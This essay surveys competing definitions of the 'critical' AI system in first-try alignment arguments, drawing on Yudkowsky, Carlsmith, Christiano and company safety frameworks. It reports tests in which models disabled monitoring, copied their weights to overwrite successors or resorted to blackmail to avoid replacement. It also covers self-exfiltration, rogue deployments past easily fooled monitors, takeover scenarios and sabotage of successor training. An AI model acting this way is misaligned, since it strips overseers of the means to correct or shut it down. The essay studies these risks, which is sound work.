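# Which AI System Is the Critical One? Competing Definitions in First-Try Arguments

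## What first-try arguments claim and why “critical” needs a definition

AI alignment is the effort to give AI systems motives that lead them to behave as their developers and users intend. People worried about catastrophe care most that the systems not seize power. A first-try argument is an argument that alignment must succeed the first time a failure would be uncorrectable, when nobody can rely on trial and error.

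Engineers mostly rely on trial and error. They build something, it breaks, they find out why, and the next version is better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks alignment researchers will not be able to work this way. His list of reasons to expect disaster, MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), concerns problems that people are not on course to solve in time "on the first critical try", whereas scientists usually get unlimited retries. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) He does not claim that alignment is impossible in principle.

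The usual explanation for why a failure would be beyond correction is that the AI has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough advantage over everyone else to take over the world if it tried. Developers can switch off a misbehaving AI that lacks this advantage, work out what went wrong and train another, but they can no longer do so once an AI has the advantage and uses it.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. One of his examples is the Viking 1 lander on Mars. NASA's engineers knew they could never repair it in person, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update meant to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and after that no further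 update could reach the lander. A misaligned AI that disempowered its overseers would also take away their means of fixing the mistake, but it would do so on purpose.

### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. At some point, a failure of alignment can no longer be corrected. This is the critical point.
2. Whatever is critical at that point must already be aligned when the point arrives.
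3. What people learned from earlier systems and situations may not carry over to it.
4. So people cannot count on trial and error to get alignment right at the critical point.

Premises 1 and 2 amount to "at some point ___ will be such that nobody can correct a failure of its alignment, so ___ must be aligned by then", and the conclusion depends a great deal on what fills the blank. Suppose a company has trained a model that could take over the world given an internet connection and a lot of computing power, but keeps it on an isolated machine with neither. Someone who fills the blank with "an AI with the ability to take over" may well say the critical point has passed, while someone who fills it with "an AI placed where it could take over" will say it comes when the model gets the connection and computing power. Yudkowsky's 2022 list of dangerous systems mixes abilities with access, and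 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes four types of decisive strategic advantage, three of which belong to sets of AI systems.

Premise 3 has no blank, but it is much of what makes the argument frightening. Yudkowsky illustrates it with another probe, the Mars Observer, which NASA lost three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess was that a valve had leaked propellant vapours, which built up in the feed lines over eleven months of weightless flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes, knew the relevant physics and could test hardware in vacuum chambers, but none of that reproduced eleven months in space.

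He argues that the gap is wider with AI and partly unavoidable. Any experiment that people are sure to survive tests an AI that could not have killed them, and a system that reasons well may know whether it is in such an experiment. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion. A commenter from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied under the post with a version of this problem for rocket engineers, in which spacecraft software has a variable set to 1 in every test and to 0 only when astronauts are aboard. Many other computations depend on that variable, and nobody can read the code.

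The same commenter separates "first" from "critical". A try is critical if its failure would be unacceptable, and it is more of a first try the more it differs from everything before it. The first rocket into orbit was very much a first try, while a space capsule identical to ten that have already flown safely is hardly one. Premise 1 is then about criticality and premise 3 about firstness, so people can work on them separately. Monitoring and layers of backup would make the try less critical, and realistic tests that the AI cannot recognise as tests would make it less different from what came before.

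The commenter expects several such first tries, not just one, as each generation of AI systems helps build the next. If the usual optimism of project teams were the only other problem, the commenter would give a single try about a two-in-three chance of success. At those odds, the chance of succeeding at two independent tries is 4/9, which is worse than even.

### How little it takes to be a critical try

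Carlsmith, who then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, noted in June 2024 that much of what sounds alarming in the phrase "first critical try" is true of almost anything. An action is a "critical try" with respect to an assumption it rests on if something terrible follows when that assumption is false. For example, when Carlsmith buys a bottle of water and takes a sip, he makes a first critical try with respect to the assumption that it contains no deadly poison. If the assumption is false, he will die and be unable to learn from the mistake. Drinking the water is still reasonable because it is extremely unlikely to contain poison.

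Having to succeed the first time is just as common. Someone who never wants an upset stomach from bottled water needs every bottle to be fine, including the first, because that is what "never" means.

A failure can also be unrecoverable but very improbable. Carlsmith imagines a small, novel science experiment near a supervolcano. If it triggered an eruption that wiped out humanity, nobody would get to try again, but he stipulates that the evidence makes this very unlikely, so the experimenters can reasonably go ahead. Premises 1 and 2 can therefore both be true in a world where alignment is easy. Concluding from them that there is a serious chance of disaster also requires some reason to think failure is likely.

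He makes a subtler point about what "getting it right" involves. Suppose the evidence about the volcano were murkier, and the experimenters put the chance of disaster at 10%. Going ahead would be reckless, but their skill in running the experiment still might not matter, because the volcano may be safe whatever they do. Similarly, a developer could be unable to rule out scheming, where an AI hides its aims and behaves well in order to gain power later, even though training happens not to produce it. Relying on luck here would be a terrible policy, but Premise 2 strictly requires only that the critical system be aligned, not that anyone have worked out how to align it.

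A commenter under *Irretrievability* asked whether there is any extinction threat that people would *not* call one-shot. Extinction is always permanent, so the word "critical" adds nothing if it only means that failure would be permanent. The most useful answer in the thread was that a try is critical when making it is likely to prevent further tries. Launching a superintelligence qualifies, because the superintelligence could stop anyone from launching another. An approaching asteroid is more like a deadline. Depending on the warning time, there might be room for two deflection missions, one, or none, and a failed mission need not rule out another. A shield close to the Earth is a different case because nobody could see whether it worked until the asteroid arrived, when it would be too late to build a better one. The thread's definition is narrower than "the worst outcome is permanent" and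 closer to what premise 1 needs.

### Right the first time, or nothing learned beforehand

The claim that something must be right the first time is about how bad it would be to fail at one point. It is easy to confuse with the claim that nothing useful can be learned beforehand, but the first can be true when the second is false. The moon landing, for example, was complex, and people got it right on the first try. Carlsmith's explanation is that people do this by working in lower-stakes settings similar enough to teach them what they need. He also points out that developers can learn from alignment failures that fall short of catastrophe, for instance by catching an AI in a failed takeover attempt.

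In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that Yudkowsky often equivocates between two claims. Christiano accepts that alignment has to be right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that "you can’t learn anything about alignment from experimentation and failures" before then. He says researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability (understanding what goes on inside a model) that nobody can yet meet, and unanswered theoretical questions, all of which ordinary research can work on.

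Christiano also thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force anyone to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific problem much less. Sam Marks, commenting on Christiano's post, complained more mildly that the "first critical try" framing downplays the importance of trial and error on tries that are not critical.

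In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky replies that critics keep answering a claim he never made, that people should get everything right from pure theory. He uses the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications France began building in 1929. France had learned from the First World War, and the forts would have done very well in that war. In 1940 Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest, where France had judged that any advance would be slow, and France fell. Yudkowsky invents a French general who denies that the coming war is a one-shot problem, arguing that there will be many small clashes and that the army has experience from the last war. The general is right on both points, but France still doesn't get a second attempt.

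Commenters on the post mostly argue about whether the charge was fair. One defender says the question was always whether people can learn *enough*, and that Christiano replaced that with *anything*. If Alice asks whether the studio will sell enough paintings to cover this month's rent, Bob doesn't answer her by saying she is downplaying how revenue pays rent. Another commenter reread the 2022 text and judged Christiano's charge a mild exaggeration ("25% strawman") and Marks's accurate, because the list is so negative about how far evidence from weaker systems will help.

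The 2022 list grants that people can gather all sorts of information from less powerful systems, so it does not literally claim that we can't learn anything from them. But it also argues at length that this information will transfer badly, so readers who conclude that "trial and error won't save us" have not misread it. That conclusion does not follow from there being a critical try. It is a separate claim and needs its own support.

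The remaining disagreement is over how much carries over from earlier systems. A commenter named Ryan says this explicitly, and adds that historical analogies do not determine the amount. Restating his view in the same thread, Marks accepts that each level of AI capability brings some probability of irrecoverable catastrophe, so there will be critical tries. He thinks preparatory work with weaker AIs can substantially change that probability, and that Yudkowsky's writing models this poorly.

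On the pessimistic side, another commenter compares the problem to nuclear testing. If a bomb of some yield might ignite the atmosphere, it does not help to first test bombs with a tenth and then a fifth of that yield. Anyone who takes comfort in gradual progress should be able to explain how the early steps make the later ones safer. Christiano offers at least the start of an explanation. He argues that developers train systems continuously as their intelligence increases, and that no foreseeable method requires a drastic leap from weak systems to strong ones. Whether this is enough depends on which differences between systems matter, which is hard to discuss without first saying which system is the critical one.

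### Two readings of “first try”

Matthew Barnett disputes the claim that humanity is doomed unless alignment works on the first try, and his argument shows how the claim can fail when "critical" refers to the wrong system. In one of the two readings he considers, people will eventually build the first general AI system, and everyone will die if it is misaligned. Barnett expects this to be false because the first general systems are likely to be too weak to disempower humanity. Developers will then have many attempts at aligning general AI before any system, or all of them together, becomes more powerful than the rest of humanity, and each attempt will supply evidence for the next.

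This looks like a sound objection to the claim that the first general AI is the critical one. It is weaker against Yudkowsky, who was talking about the first try at a *dangerous* level of intelligence and expects plenty of harmless general systems before it. Barnett anticipates this reply. He says that if "first try" just means the last system built before humans lose power, "last try" would be a better name, and that it is unclear how far it would be humanity's try, since AI would probably have done much of the research behind it. His point about the name is fair, but a system that can disempower everyone has to be aligned whatever people call it, so renaming it doesn't affect premise 2.

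On Barnett's other reading, the irreversible step is the decision to deploy AI widely, because societies that have come to depend on it could not roll it back, just as they could not roll back electricity or the internet. He grants that this may be true but denies that it is special, since nearly all technological progress is hard to reverse and, in a trivial sense, so is every decision. As with Carlsmith's bottle of water, irreversibility alone is too common to be alarming. A first-try argument based on wide deployment would have to add that deployment removes people's ability to correct *misaligned* systems, which is a much stronger claim than that people would not want to live without AI.

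### What a definition has to supply

Anyone who fills in the blank therefore owes answers to four questions.

1. What is critical? It could be one AI system, a set of them, an act of deployment, or a period in which people can still change course. Until this is settled, "it must already be aligned" has no clear subject.
2. What makes it critical? An AI's abilities might be enough on their own, or its access to networks and equipment might matter too, or the presence of other AI systems, or what people are still able to undo. The answer determines whether developers can avoid the critical point by building or deploying differently.
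3. What counts as failure, and for whom? Yudkowsky notes that the Mars Observer was one-shot for a scientist who had staked part of a career on it and plainly not for humanity. In the same way, an AI's escape from a laboratory could be irreversible for the company and recoverable for everybody else.
4. Could anyone tell at the time? Carlsmith warns that people will not necessarily know when the first critical try is happening, and Christiano expects no strong consensus that AI systems are catastrophically risky until they already pose a meaningful existential risk each year. If developers cannot recognise the critical point as it approaches, telling them to have alignment solved "by then" gives them no date to work to.

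## Critical means able to take over

In the most common version of the argument, the critical AI is a single system, the first that would succeed if it tried to take over the world. The usual reference is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom defines an AI as having a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", a definition Carlsmith quotes in a 2025 essay on AI power-seeking. An aligned AI could have this advantage for years without using it.

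The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be good enough today. So nobody could tell from a model alone whether it is able to take over, because that also depends on what everyone else has.

There is still a good reason to use this definition. An AI that would succeed if it tried to take over could get past the off switch, the security team and the army, so people would stay safe and in charge only as long as it didn't want to replace them.

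### Five dangerous systems

Yudkowsky's 2022 list, which MIRI hosts, sets the threshold at a "dangerous" level of intelligence and gives five examples. Some involve a nanosystem, meaning molecular machinery that the AI designs. In his illustration, the AI emails DNA sequences to firms that mail back proteins, then bribes or persuades someone to mix them in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds self-replicating machines that spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at once. He offers this as a lower bound on what a very capable AI could think of.

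| Case | What the system is able to do | What access it has |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Build a nanosystem | Its developers have explicitly authorised it to build one |
| (b) | Build a nanosystem, break out onto the internet and pay someone to put the ingredients together | An internet connection that it obtains without permission |
| (c) | Break out onto the internet and build something smarter than itself | However many machines it can hack |
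| (d) | Treat people as machinery to manipulate | Any two-way channel to people, authorised or not |
| (e) | Improve itself enough to do (b) or (d) | Whatever (b) or (d) would involve |

Cases (b) and (c) come closest to pure ability, because the system gets its own access. Case (a) also depends on what the developers permit. Two copies of one model might both be able to design the nanosystem but unable to break out of their computers or manipulate people. If the developers tell only one copy to build it, that copy fits case (a) and the other fits none of the five. Case (d) requires somebody at the other end of a channel, and so does (e) when the self-improvement leads to (d). So the best-known list of systems that could kill everyone already has a positional element, because whether a system belongs on it depends partly on where the developers have placed the system and what they allow it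 to do.

Yudkowsky would probably answer that an AI nearly always has the access. Elsewhere in the list he claims that a sufficiently capable AI with any "medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" could bootstrap its way to overwhelming power with little difficulty. He thinks an AI much smarter than people probably needs only for people to look at its outputs. Nobody would build a system and never look at its outputs, so the right-hand column hardly matters for such an AI.

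But this claim is about systems far more capable than they need to be to take over, and first-try arguments concern the *first* system that can. Unless progress comes in large jumps, that system will be only just able to take over, and whether it can could easily depend on an internet connection or a permission.

### Before and After

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, distinguish two periods, Before and After, which the book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, explains most fully. Before is the time when no AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. After begins when a superintelligence, or a set of them, could do so if it preferred to. Developers have to do their alignment work Before, with results that hold up After.

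The supplement adds a second condition in parentheses. Developers must align an AI before it is capable enough to kill them "or, separately, to resist being aligned". An AI might learn to protect its goals from further training long before it could defeat humanity. Its developers could then still switch it off, but they could no longer rely on training to fix it. Strictly, then, the time for aligning a given AI ends when it gains either capability.

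The mock-dictator example illustrates why testing Before is a poor guide to behaviour After. Suppose you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, and to be careful you first make him mock dictator of your town. Bob knows the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up and refuse him the real job. As the real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament and "oversee" the next election. He doesn't have that option during the trial, so the trial can't show whether he would take it.

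On this account, an AI is critical when it correctly believes that it has a realistic option of killing everyone. The 2022 list similarly says that an AI first seriously considers that option when it fully expects to beat its creators and sees little point in waiting another month to grow stronger. To be critical, an AI must therefore be able to win and know that it is.

Developers could respond by falsely convincing a weaker AI that it has a route to decisive advantage, then training it not to take that route. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this only tests AIs dim enough to believe it. They also think that being told you have a weapon is noticeably different from building one yourself and understanding it in detail. A more sophisticated version would use a theory of the AI's cognition to construct a laboratory state very similar to the one it would enter if it really could take over. But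 this approach depends entirely on the theory, which nobody can check until the real situation arrives, and by then the AI may have built successors whose internals differ from its own.

They compare this to trusting Newtonian mechanics, which passed an enormous number of tests, to deliver a payload at close to the speed of light. The delivery would fail, and the only warnings would be small anomalies such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

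This is a strong case that no test Before can exactly reproduce conditions After, but it does not settle how much a test can reveal. If an AI grabs the fake weapon, its developers learn something important and can act on it. They learn much less if it leaves the weapon alone, because it may have good motives or may have recognized the test.

### What *Irretrievability* changes

Every example in the 2022 list begins with a single system, "something smart enough" to do a particular task. Four years later, in *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky describes the dangerous condition as one where "there is a quantity of machine capability around that can kill you". That capability could be in one system or spread over many. He treats having several superintelligences police one another as one more scheme that would have to work the first time.

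The post also counts the whole project of surviving superintelligence as a single try, so some mistakes along the way may be harmless. Similarly, an entrepreneur gets many attempts at designing a good athletic shoe but usually only one at making the shoe company succeed, because the money or the employees' hope runs out. The AI only has to win before people can learn what went wrong and rebuild their defences. Yudkowsky lists "ASI would win instantaneously" among the misreadings of his view.

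Yudkowsky calls Viking 1's inaccessibility on Mars a deep problem, and the radio link used to update its software a relatively shallow solution to it. Monitoring and off switches look similarly shallow when the AI is able to take over. They help with most errors, but not with one that disables them, as Viking's last update disabled its radio link.

He compares the gap between testing an AI and deploying it with the gap NASA faced with the Mars Observer. NASA only had to get from a vacuum chamber to actual space, while developers have to get from AIs that could not kill everyone to "actual empowered superintelligence". They also understand the cognition of present AIs far less well than NASA understood space. He says anyone who expects the results of safe experiments to carry over should be willing to argue that the gap for AI is smaller than NASA's was.

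That demand is fair if the gap has to be crossed in one step, which is itself disputed. A reply from the commenter Ryan points to a different difficulty. Ryan's hopes mostly involve handing alignment research over to AIs, in which case at least three things could count as the first critical try: the whole handover, the first moment when the AIs could take over if they all conspired, or the superintelligence that those AIs eventually build. The 2022 wording would at least have pointed to a particular system. It is harder to argue that a "quantity of machine capability" does not exist, but the phrase gives developers less idea of which model they have to get right.

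### Why easy takeover simplifies the argument about motives

The definition specifies when misaligned motives would be fatal. It also affects how bad those motives have to be, which is Carlsmith's main contribution here.

Carlsmith pictures an AI choosing between its best rogue option (a way of gaining power that its developers did not intend) and its best alternative. He compares it to an employee deciding whether to hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, minds lying and stealing, fears being caught, and likes her current job, so wanting the money may not be enough to make her try.

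As a rough formula, going rogue is worthwhile if

p × (P − C) − (1 − p) × F > S

where p is the chance of success, P the value of the power gained, C the cost to the AI of doing things it dislikes on the way, F how bad failure would be, and S how satisfied it is with its best alternative. (Carlsmith doesn't assume that AIs calculate this strictly.) Take S = 50, F = 100 and C = 20, in made-up units. At even odds, P has to exceed 220, so the AI must value the power more than four times as highly as carrying on with its work.

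If the AI can take over very easily and by many different methods, its chance of success is close to 1, so it has little reason to fear failure. Its scruples also matter less, because they probably permit at least one of those methods. An AI that will not lie, for example, may find a plan that deceives people without meeting its own definition of lying. With p = 0.99 and C = 0, P only has to exceed about 52. Very slight ambition is enough, as long as the AI has even a weak preference for having the world at its disposal. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that is told to make one paperclip and takes over the world to be extra sure that it has succeeded.

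Much of the argument's appeal comes from how little it assumes about the AI's psychology. If an AI has an overwhelming advantage, almost any goal that power helps with would lead it to take over. The AI still has to plan, care about outcomes in the world and look far enough ahead to use the power it gains. An AI that cares only about finishing a coding task within ten minutes might have no time to benefit from taking over.

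Carlsmith also doubts that an AI could get around its inhibitions as easily as the classic argument supposes. If developers had really good control over these inhibitions, they could give the AI a long list of them, including honesty, a refusal to hack anything and a direct aversion to taking over. It might then be hard for the AI to find a takeover plan that violated none of them.

Bostrom's definition does not strictly require takeover to be easy. An AI might have only one reliable route to world domination and find that route repugnant. The inference from "power would be useful to it" to "it will try to seize power" also weakens quickly once success is less than nearly certain. Anyone making the argument then has to say what the AI wants, what it would have to do and what it stands to lose. Carlsmith thinks the classic literature, including some of his own earlier writing, has neglected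 this work.

*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* grants that an AI with a 10% chance of success might try to take over anyway, because it expects stronger AIs to come later and this is its best shot. Most such attempts would fail and serve as a warning, which might help people. The post replies that an AI with a 95% chance would still be in a significantly new situation, whatever people had learned from the earlier attempt. That seems right, but the definition doesn't clearly identify the critical system across the wide range between 10% and 95%.

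### Which model, by when and how well

Taken literally, the definition requires developers to align the first model able to take over before anyone runs it, even as a test. In the 2022 list, Yudkowsky argues that developers can't train an AI to be safe by running it at a lethally dangerous level of capability, seeing whether it kills the operators, and correcting it afterwards. They have to correct it at a weaker, safe level and hope that the results carry over.

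The deadline may fall before the first official test. Training involves running the model repeatedly, so a model could become able to take over partway through a training run, before anyone has scheduled an evaluation. The developers might not notice. Yudkowsky warns that an AI that understands its situation can mislead people about how capable it is, and a misaligned one would have a motive to do so. A developer who planned to stop training just before the model could take over would be relying on measurements that the AI could influence.

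The standard he sets for alignment is modest, requiring neither perfect agreement with human values nor proof. He would accept a powerful AI that carried out some enormous task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counts alignment as solved if there are any survivors. He thinks this standard is hard to meet because it has to be met the first time.

Yudkowsky argues that developers can't solve the problem by keeping to weaker systems, because one cautious company doesn't stop the others. He guesses that within two years of the first actor's gaining the capability to destroy the world, five more will have it. He therefore thinks somebody has to use an AI for a "pivotal" act, something drastic enough to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one, and any AI strong enough for that is already critical. He compares running it to running a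 nuclear core, which stays safe only while its operators actively maintain certain properties. He says that an agreement among powerful actors, such as governments, would only delay the deadline unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

### Whether any single system has to be able to take over

Carlsmith objects that a system with a decisive advantage may never need to exist. By the time the first superintelligent AI arrives, somewhat weaker AIs will have been at work for some time. These will include earlier models at the same company, which may have been used to improve the company's cybersecurity and look for holes in its monitoring. Other companies will have strong AIs too. It isn't obvious how much advantage a superintelligence would have over large numbers of fast, easily copied AIs that are only somewhat better than humans. Since an advantage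 is relative, people can try to prevent a decisive one by strengthening everyone else as well as by restraining the leader.

This is a serious objection to the claim that there must be a first single system able to take over. It is less reassuring about the danger as a whole, because the protection comes largely from other powerful AIs, which might also turn against people. Carlsmith's best guess is that even a minimal superintelligence, one that only just qualifies for the name, could cut through the best present-day containment "like butter". He hopes defences will be much better by the time one exists.

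They might not be, if progress at the end is very fast. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI of roughly human generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence, because AIs can redesign themselves and each improvement makes the next one easier. It cites the board game Go, where programs went within about a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best.

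A simple model shows how this could defeat Carlsmith's plan. If every project's capability grows exponentially at the same rate, the leader stays ahead by the same factor. Suppose instead that growth keeps speeding up, so that a project's capability is proportional to 1 divided by the days left until its own take-off. If the second project is thirty days behind the first, the leader is 1.1 times as capable as its rival when it has 300 days left. The same thirty-day lead makes it four times as capable with ten days left, and thirty-one times with one day left.

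Carlsmith mentions a model of this kind but doubts that it holds once real-world factors are included. For example, monitoring by only slightly weaker AIs might slow the leading AI, and it might have to train new AIs that are not simply itself to keep growing. Still, he calls it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have a decisive advantage if AI capabilities escalated extremely rapidly.

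The evidence on speed is mixed. The post *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, written when GPT-5.4 was a current model, observes that no sharp jump in capability had yet occurred, although companies were already using AI heavily in AI research. One commenter found this unsurprising because humans were still the bottleneck in that research, and said the real test would come when they no longer were. Another reported that Paul Christiano, long known for expecting gradual progress, now gives only a 40% chance to a slow take-off, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. That definition measures the growth of the whole economy, not the gap between the leading AI and everyone else. The economy could grow very fast without any single system becoming able to take over, if the leader's rivals were improving just as fast.

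## Critical means able to escape, resist correction or do irreversible harm

An AI too weak to take over the world might still do something its developers could not undo, such as stopping them from retraining it, copying itself onto computers they don't control, or helping to kill a great many people. Some writers, and companies that build the strongest models, set the threshold at one of these lesser abilities. The system that has to be aligned is then much weaker than the one Yudkowsky has in mind, and it arrives sooner. What counts as irreversible also varies a good deal between these abilities.

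### Resisting retraining and shutdown

Malo Bourgon of MIRI told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that an agent trying to accomplish a goal won't do very well if it lets somebody change the goal. This is the standard reason to expect AIs to resist correction. Bourgon said such resistance had been theoretical ten years earlier and was now starting to show up in test environments, where the AIs still make silly mistakes.

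Willison's *OpenAI o1 system card* quotes two such results for o1, a model from December 2024. When o1 had reason to think that it was being monitored and would be shut down for acting on its goal, in 5% of cases it tried to disable the monitoring. When it found memos about a plan to replace it, in 2% of cases it tried to copy out its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and overwrite its successor. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes a broader test, in which 16 models from several developers worked towards harmless business goals at simulated companies. Models from every developer at least sometimes turned to blackmail, leaks or similar behaviour when that was the only way to avoid being replaced or to achieve their goals.

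These tests show that models will sometimes resist in staged situations. They are much weaker evidence of whether a model could stop a real developer from correcting it.

If a model could resist correction, its developers could still delete it and go back to an earlier version. The failure would therefore be irreversible only for that model, though going back might take months and cost a lot of money. An AI that disabled its software shutdown controls would still stop when somebody cut the power, provided it was running nowhere else.

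Hidden resistance is worse than open resistance because developers who still have every means of correcting the model don't know that they should. If the model only acts as though retraining has changed its goals, they have no reason to delete it and may give it more responsibility.

### Leaving the developer's computers

In *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, singled out self-exfiltration, in which an AI copies its own weights to computers its developer does not control. It was one of many abilities that researchers were beginning to measure, along with persuasion, hacking and help with biological weapons.

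There is good reason to treat the ability to escape as special, because monitoring, usage limits, retraining and the off switch all depend on the model running where its developer can reach it. An AI able to leave could escape all of these controls at once, so they work only as long as it chooses to stay. Its motives start to matter once it can leave, even if it has no prospect of ruling the world.

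Once a model has been copied outside the developer's control, the developer can't regain sole possession of it, because deleting the original doesn't delete the copy and finding one copy doesn't prove that there are no others. But people could still respond. A frontier model needs a lot of specialised hardware, which somebody owns and can switch off. The developer would also still have the original, so investigators would know what they were looking for and could study how it behaves. A commenter in the 2026 forum thread *But have the weights left the server* compares such escapes to the computer viruses that began spreading in the early 1980s. The commenter expects damage but not a takeover, because the escaped AIs would not be superintelligent and could not improve themselves faster than AIs in the laboratories. Another commenter knows of no reason to believe that any of OpenAI's weights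 have got out, whether through an outsider or one of its own models.

An AI can also escape supervision without its weights leaving the company, by running unauthorised on the company's own machines. The evaluation group METR studied this risk in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a video about the study, Robert Wiblin reports that AI models had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments" at all four companies, to pursue goals such as getting more computing power. A METR tester working inside Anthropic found overly broad permissions, gaps in monitoring and monitors that were easy to fool. The tester also found the models "comically bad" at important parts of the process, so they could not do meaningful damage for now.

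That result is reassuring, but it won't stay valid for long. Companies can close the gaps in their monitoring, but they are also working hard to make the models more competent. METR's assessment period ended on 16 March 2026, less than five months before OpenAI announced that it had a model in a more dangerous category.

### Surviving and multiplying outside

Starting a rogue deployment is much easier for an AI than keeping it going while people try to remove it. METR's finding about minimal rogue deployments concerns only starting one. By contrast, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, "autonomous replication and adaptation" covers an AI's ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to maintain and expand its own operations. The definition also requires the AI to be able to commit crimes that add up to severe harm.

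Here the thing that people might lose is the ability to get rid of the AI, and whether they do depends on them as well as on the AI. Suppose that each month every running copy sets up r new ones on average, and defenders then find and shut down a fraction d of the total. The number of copies is multiplied each month by

(1 + r) × (1 − d)

With r = 0.5, the population grows if defenders catch less than a third of the copies each month and shrinks if they catch more. Starting from 1,000 copies, a catch rate of 30% leaves about 1,800 after a year, while a rate of 40% leaves about 280. Even at 40%, getting down to the last copy would take more than five years. These numbers are made up, and real defenders would improve, as would some of the AIs. But a modest difference in the catch rate could determine whether the same AI is a permanent problem or a temporary one.

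OpenAI does not treat replication as one of its main dangers, which it calls Tracked Categories. An ability qualifies only if it creates risks that meet five criteria. One is that the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it immediately or have no feasible way to remedy it. OpenAI placed replication in a lower tier, Research Categories, because it considered its account of how replication would cause harm not mature enough. This seems reasonable for an AI that merely survives, but it would be harder to defend for one that was multiplying faster than anybody could remove the copies.

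### Mass harm without takeover

An AI might also cause, or help cause, a disaster that kills many people but leaves the survivors in charge. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

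The deaths are irreversible, but the alignment failure that caused them may not be, because the survivors could switch off the AI, investigate, and regulate the industry. So a first-try argument that uses this threshold supports the claim that such an event must never happen, as it would for a nuclear accident, but not the claim that humanity would lose its chance to learn from mistakes.

Sabotage is hard to classify under this definition because the harm would come later, from a different system. A 2024 forum post, *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*, concerns AIs of roughly human ability, well beyond the models of its day but short of superintelligence. Such an AI might not be able to kill people on a large scale, but it could do research inside the company that trains its successors. If it quietly corrupted a safety test or the successor's training,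 the company might eventually build a far more powerful AI with bad motives and think it was safe. By the time that AI did harm, correcting it might be impossible.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. The test is whether these systems could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed, which seems right, because a company that finds a corrupted training run can throw away the model and start again.

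### How thresholds become company rules

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the company needs adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that has one. A "Critical" capability brings a qualitatively new kind of threat, and the company needs safeguards during development as well. This matters for first-try arguments because an AI might escape during testing, before it is released.

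| Company | Threshold | Main worry | What the company undertakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Critical cybersecurity: find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or carry out novel attacks from only a high-level goal | Misuse and misalignment | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI | Critical biology and chemistry: help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the work without human intervention | Mostly misuse | The same |
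| OpenAI | Critical self-improvement: fully automate AI research | Progress too fast for oversight, including loss of control over the AI | The same |
| OpenAI | Loss of control, top tier: act alone for long periods while evading monitoring | Misalignment | Deploy only if the remaining risk is acceptable; the tier is still exploratory |
| Anthropic | Weapons: help people make chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential | Misuse | Maintain filters, access controls and security |
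| Anthropic | High-stakes settings: could plausibly carry out irreversible sabotage | Misalignment | Report on the models' abilities, motives and monitoring, and on the overall risk |
| Anthropic | Automated research: replace its researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | Both | Pursue security projects, monitor internal AI development and test alignment |

The rows on misuse don't supply a first-try argument about alignment. A model that does what a terrorist asks has failed differently from one that acts on its own, and the remedies differ too, since filters and access checks do nothing about an AI that misbehaves without a malicious user. For years the companies' rules were mostly about misuse. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote that Anthropic's policy had so far come into force mainly over high-stakes human misuse. They produced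 the report as practice for misalignment obligations that might apply later.

Some of these entries are also weaker than the word "rule" suggests. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its AIs will not commit irreversible sabotage, but says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists what the company promises to do regardless of its competitors. At the sabotage threshold, it promises to describe its models' capabilities and how it monitors them. Anthropic could keep this promise while running a dangerously misaligned model.

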